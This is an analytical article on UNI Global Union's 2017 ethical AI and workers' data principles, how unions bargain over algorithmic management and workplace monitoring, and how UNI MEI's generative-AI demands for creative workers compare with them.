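# UNI Global Union's AI principles and their use by UNI MEI in the creative industries

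## UNI Global Union, UNI MEI and the ten AI principles of 2017

UNI Global Union is an international federation of trade unions in the service industries, with its head office in Nyon, Switzerland. The Directors Guild of America, a member, says on its page *UNI Global* that the federation has 900 unions with over 20 million workers. According to the World Economic Forum, these workers live in more than 150 countries and work in finance, commerce, post, IT, the media and other services. Four older federations merged to form UNI in 2000.

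In 2017 UNI Global Union published *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, along with a companion set of principles on workers' data. The document presents its ten artificial intelligence (AI) principles as "concrete demands" for unions, shop stewards and workers. UNI's media, entertainment and arts sector, UNI MEI, has since made related demands about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on existing material. How much any of these demands helps a worker depends largely on who has the power to act on them.

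### What UNI can do and what its affiliates do

A collective agreement is a contract on pay and conditions between a union and an employer or an employers' association. At national level, UNI's member unions, which it calls affiliates, negotiate and sign these agreements rather than UNI itself. The affiliates also call strikes and pursue employers who break the agreements. As a global union federation, UNI coordinates its affiliates, publishes model demands, lobbies governments and international bodies, and rallies support for affiliates in disputes.

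The statutes of UNI Europa, UNI's European regional organisation, give a fair picture of how this works. UNI Europa (2021) undertakes to coordinate its affiliates' activities, represent them before the European institutions, spread information and assist affiliates "in times of difficulty". It may also negotiate agreements in the region, but only on a mandate from its executive committee, most of whose members come from the affiliates. It can set and promote common policies, but its listed methods do not include ordering an affiliate to propose a particular clause in negotiations.

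UNI itself signs one kind of contract, the global framework agreement, which is a deal between a global union federation and a multinational company that covers the company's operations in many countries. Most such agreements rely on the company's goodwill and on pressure from its unions. The Bangladesh Accord on garment factory safety is a stronger model because it allowed the unions to take a brand to binding arbitration. UNI was one of the main organisations behind the Accord, which clothing brands first signed in 2013.

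UNI MEI divides its work in the same way, on a smaller scale. When Matthew Loeb of IATSE, the North American union of film and stage crews, was re-elected president of UNI MEI, he spoke of its "140 member unions & guilds", UNI Global Union reported. Its European branch brings together over 70 unions and guilds of technicians, screenwriters, directors and other workers in film, broadcasting, theatre and the visual arts, according to UNI Europa's *Media, Entertainment & Arts*. UNI Europa's *Engaging people and empowering union action in the media entertainment and arts* gives their combined membership as 200,000 in 2022, when their delegates met to set priorities for the next four years. The branch also takes part in European social dialogue (organised talks between unions and employers) on audiovisual work and on live performance.

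Much of the rest is campaigning. UNI Global Union's *Media, Entertainment & Arts* describes Time For Rest, a joint campaign against long hours in film and television, and the Directors Guild values UNI MEI for its lobbying in Brussels on fair pay for film artists. UNI can also reach workers with little union presence. UN News (2026) covered its work with people in the data supply chain, including content moderators, whom it is trying to unite in a global alliance. So UNI MEI can draft a clause on AI and send it to every screenwriters' guild in Europe, but each guild still has to get its own producers to agree to it.

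### The ten principles

Many English-language readers will know the principles from an abridged version such as the OECD's *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018), which omits some of the clauses a negotiator would most want, including the right to appeal to a human. These clauses are in the full text, which the Spanish union CCOO hosts as UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*. The table keeps UNI's numbering but groups the principles by who would mainly have to act.

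| Demand on | Principle | What UNI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 1. Transparency | A way to discover how and why the system made a particular decision |
| The system | 2. Ethical black box | A recorder of what the system did, on what basis, and with what ethical considerations built in |
| The system | 3. People and planet | Respect for dignity, freedom, privacy, diversity and human rights throughout the system's life, and protection of ecosystems |
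| The system | 5. Absence of bias | Checks for harmful bias by gender, race, sexual orientation or age, so that the system does not spread it |
| The employer | 4. Human-in-command | Machines that remain legal tools, under the control and responsibility of people or companies |
| The employer | 7. Just transition | Retraining and new work for displaced workers, with government help, and equal basic rights in every form of employment |
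| Governments | 6. Shared benefits | Wide and fair distribution of the wealth from AI, and policies to narrow digital divides |
| Governments | 8. Global governance | Global and regional bodies on decent work and ethical AI, with unions among their members |
| Governments | 9. No responsibility for robots | Legal responsibility that always rests with a person |
| Governments | 10. No AI arms race | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons, cyber warfare included |

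The grouping is rough because UNI put several employer duties into principles that look purely technical. Principle 1 is the best example. After defining a transparent system, UNI adds rights that a union can write into a contract. Workers should have the right to demand transparency in a system's decisions, to appeal against those decisions and have a human review them, and to be consulted on the system's development and deployment.

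UNI puts transparency first because nobody can check compliance with the other nine principles without it. But it does not ask for source code. In UNI's view, open source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency, since a system can be too complex to understand even for people who have all the code. This position is sensible for a union because employers often buy their software and may have no right to disclose the code, and few shop stewards could use it. Worker representatives have sometimes gone further. During the 2025 talks at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, one proposal would have given platform workers and their representatives access to source code. Employers in the United States objected so strongly that they urged their government to stay in the ILO to oppose it, according to Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO Convention on Decent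 Work in the Platform Economy*.

It is harder to explain "how and why" than UNI's wording suggests. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines state that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output, and in such cases recommend traceability, audits and open communication about what the system can do. This makes the right of appeal more important, because a manager who cannot reconstruct how a program produced a low performance score can still review the worker's record and make a new judgment.

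UNI sets no deadline for an appeal and does not specify whether the reviewer may overturn the decision or whether a dismissal takes effect in the meantime. Its call for consultation covers the development of a system, so talks would have to start before anyone uses it. In Eco-Business' *Q&A*, UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, still argues for a say in the rollout of AI. But an employer can consult and then go ahead anyway, so a union that wants a veto, or a trial period with a joint review at the end, has to bargain for it separately.

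In Principle 4, UNI also calls for workers to have a "right of explanation" when an employer uses AI in personnel procedures such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. The explanation would cover the individual decision, such as why an applicant was rejected, rather than how the screening tool works in general. Hiring is a difficult case because a collective agreement usually covers people who already work for the employer, so a rejected applicant may have no standing to use a clause granting this right unless the union can enforce it on the applicant's behalf.

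The rest of principle 4, on human command, requires that machines keep the legal status of tools and that "legal persons" keep control of them and responsibility for them at all times. An employer who accepts this cannot blame the software for an unlawful dismissal. But a company is also a legal person, so it could satisfy the letter of the rule by accepting full responsibility for an automated rota that no human ever looks at. Human-in-command settles who answers for a decision without guaranteeing that a human makes it, so a union that cares about human decision-making needs the right of appeal as well. UNI Europa (2019) repeated the approach in a position on AI from its IT and communications sector. Principle 4 also gives workers a claim to the data that AI systems generate, which UNI develops in the companion data principles.

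### The ethical black box

Principle 2 proposes a practical way to obtain transparency. The idea comes from robotics. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, two British researchers, argued in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, so that investigators could work out after an accident what the machine had sensed and why it had acted. UNI's version would record a robot's movements and sensor data, along with all of its decisions and the basis for each one. UNI wants the record to be simple and quick to read, and hopes that the data would also help robots explain their actions in ordinary language.

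It also includes information on the ethical considerations built into the system, which a flight recorder lacks. In practice this is a second kind of record. A log of events accumulates while the system runs, but no recorder can produce an account of design choices, such as which measures of performance the designers used and what they did about workers with disabilities. Somebody has to write that account beforehand.

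Most of UNI's members work with software rather than robots, so the principle has to be adapted for them. For a scheduling program, a useful black box would record the input data, the program version, the rota it produced and any changes a manager made by hand. UNI does not specify who would hold the record, how long they would keep it, or whether a union representative could open it. Employers are likely to resist on these points. The black box also has a drawback for workers, since a device that stores everything a warehouse robot senses will store a good deal about the people around it.

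### The "8798" algorithm

Principle 7, on just transition, is mostly familiar union policy: retraining programmes and chances to change jobs at the company's expense, government help for those who lose their work, and access to social security and lifelong learning for everyone, whatever their form of employment. It contains no notice periods or pay guarantees. It also includes the strangest proposal in the text, that every AI system check whether its use complies with workers' rights under human rights law, ILO conventions and collective agreements. UNI suggests that an algorithm "8798", built into the system, could do this. In case of failure, the system must shut down.

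The number combines the numbers of two ILO conventions. Convention 87 (1948) protects the freedom of workers and employers to form and join organisations of their own choosing without prior authorisation. It also protects the freedom of those organisations to run their own affairs. Convention 98 (1949) protects workers against discrimination for union membership or activity and unions against interference by employers, and it commits states to encouraging voluntary collective bargaining.

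A programmer would probably find this hard to turn into code. The conventions are treaties that place duties on the states that ratify them. The programmer needs a condition that the program can test against its own inputs and outputs, and much of what the conventions cover never passes through a workplace system. For example, scheduling software does not record an employer's refusal to meet the union.

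Motive is a further difficulty, because a dismissal breaches Convention 98 if the reason is union membership but may be proper otherwise. A rota that keeps two union organisers on opposite shifts might be retaliation, or it might reflect the hours they asked for. To look for a pattern, the algorithm would need data on who belongs to the union, which many workers would rather keep from their employer and which European data protection law treats as specially sensitive.

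Even with the membership list, the numbers in one workplace are often too small to tell discrimination from chance. Suppose that 60 of 200 employees are union members and that a system picks ten people for redundancy, five of them members. A system that ignored membership would pick three members on average, but it would pick five or more about one time in seven by chance. If the algorithm shuts the system down at five, it will often stop systems that don't discriminate, and if it acts only at eight or nine, it will miss much real discrimination.

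UNI's shutdown rule does not define failure or specify who may restart the system. Stopping a hiring tool for a week is an inconvenience, but stopping payroll, or a robot that helps nurses lift patients, would hurt the workers the rule is supposed to protect.

UNI wrote only that such an algorithm "could" serve the purpose, and the proposal is probably best read as a demand that still lacks a mechanism. In a later statement on Scoop, the International Trade Union Confederation, which unites national union centres, turned the same concern into a rule about conduct that people can apply: AI "must not be used to undermine" freedom of association and the right to organise. A negotiator could also make the shutdown idea workable by asking for a clause under which the employer suspends a system once the union has shown good grounds for a complaint, until a joint committee has examined it.

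### Where the wording came from

UNI lists its sources at the end of the document. A good part of its general language comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in January 2017 after a conference of AI researchers. UNI's sixth principle repeats word for word Asilomar's call for AI to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and its third draws on Asilomar's list of human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reprints both sets of principles.

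UNI changed some of what it copied from the Asilomar principles. Those principles would give people control of "the data they generate", while UNI's would give workers control of the data that AI systems generate, which on a natural reading includes the scores and predictions a system produces about those workers. UNI also wants autonomous weapons banned, whereas the Asilomar principle is that an arms race in them should be avoided.

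Principle 9 derives from the robotics principles of Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which a group including Winfield and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson published in 2011. The EPSRC principles state that robots are tools and products, that humans are the responsible agents, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. UNI also cites a 2017 article by Bryson explaining those principles. The human-in-command rule comes from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups. In a 2017 opinion, the committee asked that machines remain machines and that people keep control of them. UNI reworded this in more legal terms, referring to tools and legal persons. UNI's definition of transparency closely follows a text by the engineers' association IEEE,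 but UNI added workers' rights to appeal and consultation.

So the general ethics is mostly borrowed. This is not a serious fault in a document meant for bargaining, because an employer will find it harder to dismiss a demand that AI researchers and engineers have already endorsed. UNI's own contribution is the workers' rights it added.

### Clarke's comparison and the problem of enforcement

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and visiting professor of computer science, collected 30 sets of principles on AI and on the ethics of information technology and consolidated them into a master list of 50. UNI's text reflects 11 of the 50, or 22 per cent. The accompanying article, *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (Clarke, 2019), reports an average of 10 across all the documents, even though the scoring gave credit for any trace of an idea. Non-governmental organisations averaged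 23 per cent, and companies, industry bodies and professional associations averaged 13 per cent. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines reached 74 per cent.

The score probably understates how much UNI's principles cover. In *Responsible AI Technologies, Artefacts, Systems and Applications*, Clarke (2019) published a cross-reference table alongside the article, showing where each point came from. UNI gets no credit for human review of decisions, explanations to the people affected or freedom of association. Its full text covers all three, if only in part, but the extracts in Clarke's sourcebook leave them out. On human review, for example, UNI provides for it after a decision, while Clarke wants it before anyone acts. Counting all three would raise UNI's score to 14. The principle on just transition also earned nothing, because the master list has no item on retraining or social security.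 Clarke was measuring how completely each document covers responsible AI in general, and a union negotiator would want a different measure.

Clarke's more serious objection, which applies to every document in the collection, is that they impose no obligations on any organisation, nobody can enforce them, and any influence they have comes from the threat of public anger. Clarke concedes that no authority can impose the 50 principles either.

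In the document itself, UNI calls for unions and their shop stewards to write the principles into the collective agreements they negotiate and into global framework agreements with multinationals. The English introduction, reprinted in the OECD's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, says they "must" do this. This is a good but partial answer to Clarke's objection that principles have no force of their own, since a collective agreement is one of the few ways a private organisation can give them some. In many countries a court or an arbitrator will enforce such an agreement. In Britain the law presumes that the parties did not intend it to be legally binding, so unions there depend more on their industrial strength. UNI Europa also told the European Commission that agreements "across all levels and sectors" should deal with AI, according to its own report of its response to the draft ethics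 guidelines.

UNI has to lobby for some of the ten principles, because no employer can stop an AI arms race or set up a global governance body. It had some success in 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI that UNI had worked on with the OECD's trade union advisory committee. Under it, governments should ensure a fair transition for workers, including through social dialogue. UNI Global Union reported that Hoffman welcomed the Recommendation because AI "should not be self-regulated and left to the big tech companies". But the Recommendation does not bind governments, and UNI had called for a global convention on ethical AI. The closest so far is the narrower Convention 193, which the ILO adopted in June 2026 and which Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* describes as the first global labour standard devoted to platform work.

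Bargaining also reaches only workers who have a union. In remarks published by UNI Global Union, a speaker at a UNI event on AI pointed out that many of the changes are happening where there are no unions. UNI admitted in 2017 that only a few company agreements anywhere contained rights of the kind it was demanding. More do now, and UNI Europa has built a database of AI clauses in collective agreements. Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* notes that many of them include protections such as a right to contest decisions made by AI systems. A union that wants to add to them will have to write more exact terms than UNI did, because an arbitrator can easily tell whether a named manager reviewed a dismissal within ten days but can do little with a promise that AI will serve people and planet.

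## Claiming workers' data rights and limiting algorithmic management

UNI Global Union's companion document on data, *Top 10 Principles for Workers' Data Privacy and Protection*, comes closer to the exact terms an arbitrator can apply. It covers what data an employer may feed into a system, while the AI principles cover what the system may do to a worker. The document is undated. The 2017 AI principles refer to it, so some version existed by then, but a footnote in a 2019 UNI Europa paper dates it to 2018.

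UNI lists three European sources for the data principles: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018; a 2015 Council of Europe recommendation on employment data; and a 2017 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. Employers in the EU therefore already have many of the duties in the principles. For their workers, a collective agreement mainly adds a second way to enforce those duties.

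### From notice to enforcement

Before switching on a monitoring system, the employer must tell workers what it is for, which categories of personal data it will collect, who will receive the data, how long the data will be kept, and how workers can see and correct their own records. The same duty applies when the purpose changes, because monitoring tends to spread. For example, a company may install a door-card system for security and later use it to report lateness.

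If the technology could put people at high risk, for example by profiling them or making automated decisions, the employer must also carry out a privacy impact assessment. Data minimisation limits what the employer may collect. Only the right people may use the right data, for the right purposes and for the right length of time, and the employer must be able to prove this to a regulator.

A separate principle covers biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris scans. According to its heading, biometric data and "personally identifiable information" must be exempt, but the text allows employers to process biometric data if no less intrusive means exist and proper safeguards are in place. A union that wants a ban therefore has to write its own. The heading can't be meant literally, because names and bank details also identify people and employers need them to run a payroll. Location tracking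 is allowed if it is necessary for a legitimate purpose and does not become continuous monitoring, but one of the permitted purposes is the "efficient running" of the organisation, which a delivery company could interpret very broadly.

Once the system is running, workers may ask at reasonable intervals what data the employer holds on them and where it came from, and may have records corrected, blocked or erased. Platform workers may take their ratings with them to another platform. UNI's introduction goes further than the detailed principle, claiming a right for workers and union representatives to "edit and delete" data. The detailed principle also lets representatives see only the personal data they need to represent workers or check compliance with an agreement.

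The right of explanation from the AI principles extends here to decisions that use data from outside the company. For instance, a rejected applicant could ask whether a recruiter had used a purchased prediction about their health. UNI also wants a joint data governance body, training for the shop stewards who sit on it, and a company or sectoral agreement to enforce all the principles. Where there is no collective bargaining, UNI wants the employer to set up the governance body itself. This is a weak substitute because the employer would presumably choose the members.

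The right of access is useful even without an agreement, but it has limits. In March 2022, Amazon workers in five countries asked the company for their data under the GDPR, with help from UNI and the privacy group NOYB. The replies were inadequate and left the purposes and legal basis of the processing unclear, according to UNI Global Union's *Algorithmic Management* (2023). Complaints to regulators have had more effect. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho about €2.5 million each in 2021, partly because they profiled riders without human review.

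### Why UNI rejects consent

Under the first principle, consent "cannot, and should not" be the legal basis for processing data at work. UNI gives no reason, but in the 2017 opinion on its source list, the data protection authorities argued that employees can almost never consent freely, as the GDPR requires, because they depend on their employer. For example, a worker whose temporary contract is up for renewal next month will probably sign a supervisor's form agreeing to keystroke logging, whether or not they mind being logged.

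Without consent, an employer must usually show that the processing is necessary for the employment contract, for a legal duty, or for a legitimate interest that outweighs the worker's own. A union can dispute any of these claims by pointing to a less intrusive method, whereas a signed consent form tends to end the discussion. Individual consent also works poorly when monitoring covers a whole department. If three people out of fifty refuse, they stand out, and their refusal does not protect the other forty-seven.

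There are fair objections to a flat rule against relying on workers' consent. The GDPR does not forbid employee consent, and the authorities accept it where refusing has no consequences, as with a photograph for the staff web page. The other legal grounds also let an employer monitor workers who object, if its interests outweigh theirs. A better clause would let workers refuse where refusal is realistic, but state that a signature alone never justifies monitoring. It would also be compatible with UNI MEI's demand for performers' consent to digital replicas. UNI has since taken a similar line on the sale of workers' data, which its 2023 guide allows only with the consent of all parties because individual consent "is not sufficient".

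### The right to call for a veto

If workers can't protect themselves by withholding consent, they need another way to refuse monitoring, and the second principle provides one. If monitoring is suspected of infringing privacy or human dignity, the employer must consult the workers, who may "call for a veto". The veto lasts until the employer has proved in writing that the monitoring respects the workers' rights, and the workers have approved it. The idea was not new, since the Council of Europe recommendation already called for the agreement of employees' representatives in similar circumstances.

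The wording is vague, though. A right to "call for" a veto could mean only a right to ask for one, and UNI doesn't specify whose suspicion counts, how workers give their approval, or what happens if they never do. A negotiator could name the union as the party that triggers the suspension, set a deadline for the employer's written case, and send a deadlock to an arbitrator. Arbitration would also help with the obvious objection from employers that a permanent veto could block security cameras after a robbery.

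Some workers already have similar protections. Italian law requires employers to get the agreement of workers' representatives or, failing that, a permit from the labour inspectorate before installing equipment that can monitor staff. In Canada, a 2015 agreement at the Ryerson students' association requires six weeks' notice of technological change and bars the change until the union has agreed.

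The German route is slower. In early 2019 the works council (an elected staff body) at Amazon's Alexa office in Berlin asked the company to stop using performance data in evaluations. Talks failed in May and the dispute went to an arbitration board. In December 2020 Amazon agreed to stop using algorithmic feedback on individuals and to keep such data out of promotions and dismissals. Because a dispute can last nearly two years, a veto clause has to specify whether the employer can use the system in the meantime.

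### From data rights to algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, or to help managers do so. UNI approached the issue partly through data rights. In its 2019 position paper on AI, UNI Europa identified a gap in the GDPR, which requires companies to document how they comply but gives unions no automatic right to see the documents or to negotiate over the purposes of the data processing. It proposed a council of workers and managers that would audit algorithms, answer employees' questions and help whistleblowers. It also warned that workers will do whatever the system measures, so that helping a colleague becomes "worthless" if it isn't scored.

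UNI has published two guides for negotiators. Briône's *Algorithmic Management*, from 2020, covers recruitment, everyday workplace decisions and performance management. The second, which UNI Global Union released in May 2023, concentrates on performance management and is more useful for bargaining. It calls for at least 90 days' notice before a system is introduced. It also says that the person who hears an appeal must have the power to override the algorithm, which the AI principles do not specify. Finally, it requires employers to record algorithmic decisions and the reasons for them, which is a workable version of the ethical black box for software.

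The guide is stricter than the data principles on biometric data, since it tells unions to demand a ban. It offers two rules on discipline. The weaker one bars discipline based "solely" on monitoring, except for gross misconduct or unlawful behaviour. The stronger one keeps monitoring results out of discipline altogether unless there is an egregious violation. Unions should prefer the stronger rule, because under the weaker one a manager can nearly always cite another reason alongside the monitoring results.

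Spanish unions have already negotiated the kind of joint body UNI wants. Their 2021 agreement with the delivery company Just Eat created an algorithm committee with equal numbers from each side and guarantees human review of automated decisions. American football players, who have more bargaining power than most service unions, obtained more. Under their 2020 agreement, a joint committee must approve the sensors that collect data on players and can retain its own experts, and an independent arbitrator can hear grievances.

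### A call centre buys scoring software

Suppose a call centre with 200 agents plans to buy software that transcribes every call, rates the agent's tone and use of the script, and ranks agents each week. The table puts the demands from UNI's texts in a sensible order. UNI doesn't list stopping points, so those in the right-hand column are an interpretation of its demands.

| Step | What the union asks for | Answer that should stop the rollout |
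|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | 90 days' notice, with the purpose, data, recipients, storage period and any new productivity targets | The employer can't explain the purpose or what the vendor does with the recordings |
| 2. Assessment | A joint study of privacy, stress, breaks and bias, with help from the union's own expert | The employer never considered a lighter method, such as reviewing a few calls a month |
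| 3. Limits | Use for coaching and quality only, with no ranking and no individual productivity targets | The employer insists on automatic warnings or pay cuts |
| 4. Trial | A trial period without consequences for staff, and a comparison of scores across groups | Agents with certain accents score lower and nobody can explain why |
| 5. Agreement | Access to one's own scores, a human appeal, a deletion date and regular joint reviews | Nobody has the authority to change a score |

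The purpose comes first because it determines what is necessary. If the company wants to train new agents, a sample of calls is enough. The law may require a bank to record calls, but that doesn't oblige it to score them. Rating tone raises a separate problem in the EU, where the AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

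Even accurate software makes many errors when it checks every call. An agent who takes 60 calls a day handles 1,260 in a month of 21 working days. If the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of good calls, an agent who has done nothing wrong gets about 25 false flags a month, so a rule that three flags trigger a warning would lead to warnings for everyone. Human review can correct these errors, but listening to 25 six-minute calls for each of 200 agents would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time reviewers. A promise of human review for every flag therefore has little value unless the employer budgets for reviewers.

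UNI's guide for unions says employers shouldn't collect the content of conversations, but it also accepts audio recording for coaching and quality assurance. A call centre can't follow both, so the agreement has to specify which calls the company records and who may listen to them.

These demands are realistic for the industry. The Communications Workers of America has bargained over call monitoring since the early 1980s and has won clauses that require employers to tell agents when they are being monitored and prevent them from using the results for discipline. Italian unions and several call centre companies agreed that Afiniti, a prediction program, may be used to track overall business performance and customers' view of quality, but not individual agents. In Texas, Santander workers without a recognised union campaigned against Call Miner, which rated their tone of voice, and by January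 2018 the bank had stopped using it as the main evaluation tool.

UNI also has a global agreement, signed in December 2022, with Teleperformance, a call centre company that then had over 410,000 employees. Its section on surveillance is based on the principles of proportionality and "non-excessiveness". A local union can cite these principles in bargaining, but negotiators still have to set numerical limits in the local agreement.

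### How many agreements contain such clauses

The best-known figures come from a study for UNI Europa and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* (2024) announced the study on 15 March 2024. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* dates it to December 2024, but the text from that month, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management*, is a short summary with no new data.

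The full study, *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, reports on a 2023 online survey of UNI Europa affiliates in 43 countries, which received 148 responses from 32 of them. Twenty per cent reported a collective agreement that deals with AI, 69 per cent had none and 11 per cent didn't know. These percentages are based on only 90 responses, so the 20 per cent is about 18 people. The respondents were individual officials, some perhaps from the same union, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true share of unions with an agreement may well have been lower. The 42 per cent who were bargaining on AI included some whose talks were not strictly collective bargaining.

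The most common reason survey respondents gave for the lack of AI clauses in agreements was that discussion had only just begun, which 17 of them cited. Another 12 thought such clauses weren't necessary yet, and only seven said an employer had refused to discuss AI. So at that stage the novelty of the subject was a bigger obstacle than employers' resistance.

Brunnerová and colleagues also collected 31 agreements and analysed 30. Half were Spanish, eight were German, and nine came from manufacturing, although the study was about services. Twenty-two agreements covered training on new AI tools, and 18 covered union involvement in new technology. Only three dealt with monitoring and surveillance, and one with the use of AI in recruitment, work organisation or assessment. So unions had made the least progress on the main issues in the call centre example. Of the 90 respondents, 68 per cent had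 not yet bargained over a right to overturn automated decisions but wanted to.

UNI Europa and the foundation launched their clause database along with the study. OECD Global Deal counted 23 agreements in it, sorted under eight topics. In October 2025, Euronews (2025) still reported 23 European agreements mentioning algorithmic management. Kahancová, Medas and colleagues (2026), in *Regulierung als Innovationsmotor*, report 108 newly collected agreements from a second wave of research and 195 survey responses across 2023 and 2025. They also found a clear rise in the share of unions bargaining on AI, though fewer people answered the second survey.

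Much of the growth comes from Spain. The country's two largest union confederations committed in 2023 to including AI clauses in all their agreements, and the first study found that most Spanish clauses from that year were brief and general. Italian clauses look more useful. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), Birte Dedden of UNI Europa praises Italian contact centre agreements for naming the technology, such as chatbots or scheduling algorithms, and setting rules for it. A clause that refers only to "new technologies" leaves the two sides to argue later about whether it covers a software update. In the same interview, Oliver Philipp of the foundation warns that even the best agreement is worthless if management ignores it.

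Enforcement requires expertise, but Euronews reported that unions can't afford to hire algorithm experts. German works councils may appoint an outside IT specialist, and some American unions have made employers pay for a technology coordinator. Other unions could bargain for either. UNI Europa also wants legislation, which it calls an "AI Act for the workplace". In December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations to the Commission, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, but it creates no rights for workers by itself.

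### Sharing the gains, and the workers behind AI

Limits on surveillance don't determine who benefits when software raises productivity. In her interview with Eco-Business, Hoffman also called for shorter hours, higher wages and new skills. The 2023 guide suggests that unions ask for a share of productivity gains, either in money or in shorter hours at the same salary. If software cuts the average call from six minutes to five, an agent who spends 36 hours a week on calls could handle the same number in 30. To claim those six hours, or the money for them, a union has to ask for the productivity figures during the notice period, before the employer includes the saving in its staffing plan.

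UNI's work in the data supply chain covers content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, often with a quota to meet, and data labellers, who mark up the examples used to train models. Moderators' unions launched a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025 with UNI's support. In the 2026 WageIndicator interview, Dedden and Philipp described workers in Kenya and the Philippines organising over health and safety. UNI's guide had already noted that moderators may need extra mental health support.

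Contractors employ many of these workers, but the technology company that buys the service sets the targets, so an agreement with the contractor alone may not lower a quota. The data principles also do little to give labellers rights over the labels they produce, because the principles cover data about workers, and a label on a photograph is mostly not data about the worker who made it. UNI Europa's 2019 paper went further and asked employers to share the profits from selling or licensing "worker-generated data". A union would have to establish in its own agreement whether that phrase includes labels.

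## How UNI MEI's demands on generative AI compare with the 2017 principles

Creative workers also supply AI companies with training material, usually without knowing it. A generative model's output can then compete with the people whose scripts, recordings and images it learned from. In 2023, as the EU institutions began their final negotiations on the AI Act, UNI MEI, the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) and eleven other groups of authors, performers and artists complained about both problems. In their joint statement, *Journalists and creative workers call for a human-centric approach to regulating AI*, they also warned that their members might have to compete with their own digital replicas. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice, face or body that can give a performance the person did not give.

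The losses could be large, though they are hard to forecast. UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, projects that music creators could lose 24 per cent of their revenue by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). Visionary Analytics' *Shaping GenAI for a sustainable and fair services economy* (2026) gives an estimate of 21 per cent, or €12 billion, for audiovisual creators. That estimate comes from a 2024 study by a consultancy and CISAC, a confederation of the societies that collect authors' royalties. CISAC has an interest in showing large losses.

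UNI's 2017 principles do not cover copyright, training on creative works or digital replicas. UNI wrote them mainly for systems that make decisions about workers, such as whom to hire or dismiss. When a studio trains a voice model on a dubbing actor's recordings, the actor has no such decision to appeal. UNI's claim to the data that AI systems generate might cover the synthetic voice, but not the recordings used to train the model.

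### The demands of March 2024

UNI MEI's executive committee set out its own demands on generative AI on 14 March 2024, on behalf of 140 unions and 500,000 workers. The two-page text, UNI Global Union's *Crew Unions' Negotiations With the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2024), is mostly a message of support for IATSE and other American crew unions, which were about to bargain with the alliance representing the Hollywood studios. In the two sentences on generative AI, UNI MEI calls for workers to have a right to consent, "meaningful participation" and full transparency when companies develop or deploy the technology, and for unions everywhere to negotiate for these rights. It also calls for fair compensation, so that workers share in the benefits.

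UNI MEI did not specify what workers would consent to. For an actor, it would most obviously be the copying of their face or voice. Set carpenters and camera assistants, whose unions were the ones bargaining that spring, have no performance to copy, so their consent would have to mean a say in whether the production uses AI in their department. One person can hardly exercise that alone. "Fair compensation" is equally unclear, since it could mean a fee for each use, a share of licensing income or a general pay rise.

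Johannes Studinger, the head of UNI MEI, gave a more general rule at a conference in October 2024: AI should augment creative work, not displace it. "Creation is a human activity," Studinger said, according to UNI Global Union's *How creative and cultural workers shape Generative AI* (2024). Studinger also noted that unions were already negotiating over AI that improves production planning and gives workers more flexibility, which would help crews who work long days. But the same tool can augment one job and displace another. Software that sorts a week's footage overnight gives the editor more time to edit, but the assistant who used to sort the footage may lose their job. A negotiator applying Studinger's rule therefore has to name the jobs it protects.

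### What carried over from 2017

The table compares the 2017 principles with UNI MEI's March 2024 statement, Studinger's remarks and the joint letters UNI MEI has signed since 2023.

| Subject | UNI's 2017 principles | UNI MEI on generative AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How and why a system made a decision | Full transparency in development and deployment, including which works trained a model | Carried over, with a wider object |
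| Human control | Human-in-command | A "human-centred approach", with AI that augments creative work | Carried over, but less exact |
| Participation | Consultation on development and deployment | "Meaningful participation" in both | Carried over |
| Shared benefits | Wide distribution of AI's wealth, mainly through governments | Fair compensation, mainly through bargaining | Carried over, but now a demand on employers |
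| Consent | None | Consent to training on a person's work, voice or likeness | New |
| Payment for training and replicas | None | Pay for the material that goes into a model and for what comes out | New |
| Ethical black box | A recorder of what a system did and why | None | Dropped |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban | None | Dropped |

UNI MEI's executive committee did not cite the 2017 principles, so the overlap may come as much from common union vocabulary as from borrowing. The media unions do take part in UNI's wider work on AI. UNI Global Union reported that on 11 November 2024 they and unions from the IT and communications sector presented their own cases at an all-day session in Nyon on bargaining over new technology.

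The demand for transparency has changed the most, because a screenwriter needs to know which scripts a company copied rather than why a model produced a particular word. UNI MEI, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA) and eleven other groups explained the limits of this demand in a June 2025 letter to the European Parliament, ECSA's *Protecting the rights of creators and artists* (2025). They want AI companies to disclose their training data, which they compare to a list of ingredients, but say the recipe for the model could stay secret. In 2017, UNI also decided not to ask for source code.

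A list of training works would also serve part of the purpose of the ethical black box. The signatories went further and asked for a legal presumption that AI companies have used protected works. A company without records would then have to prove that it had not copied a script, whereas the lack of a black box would mostly hurt the worker who needed it as evidence.

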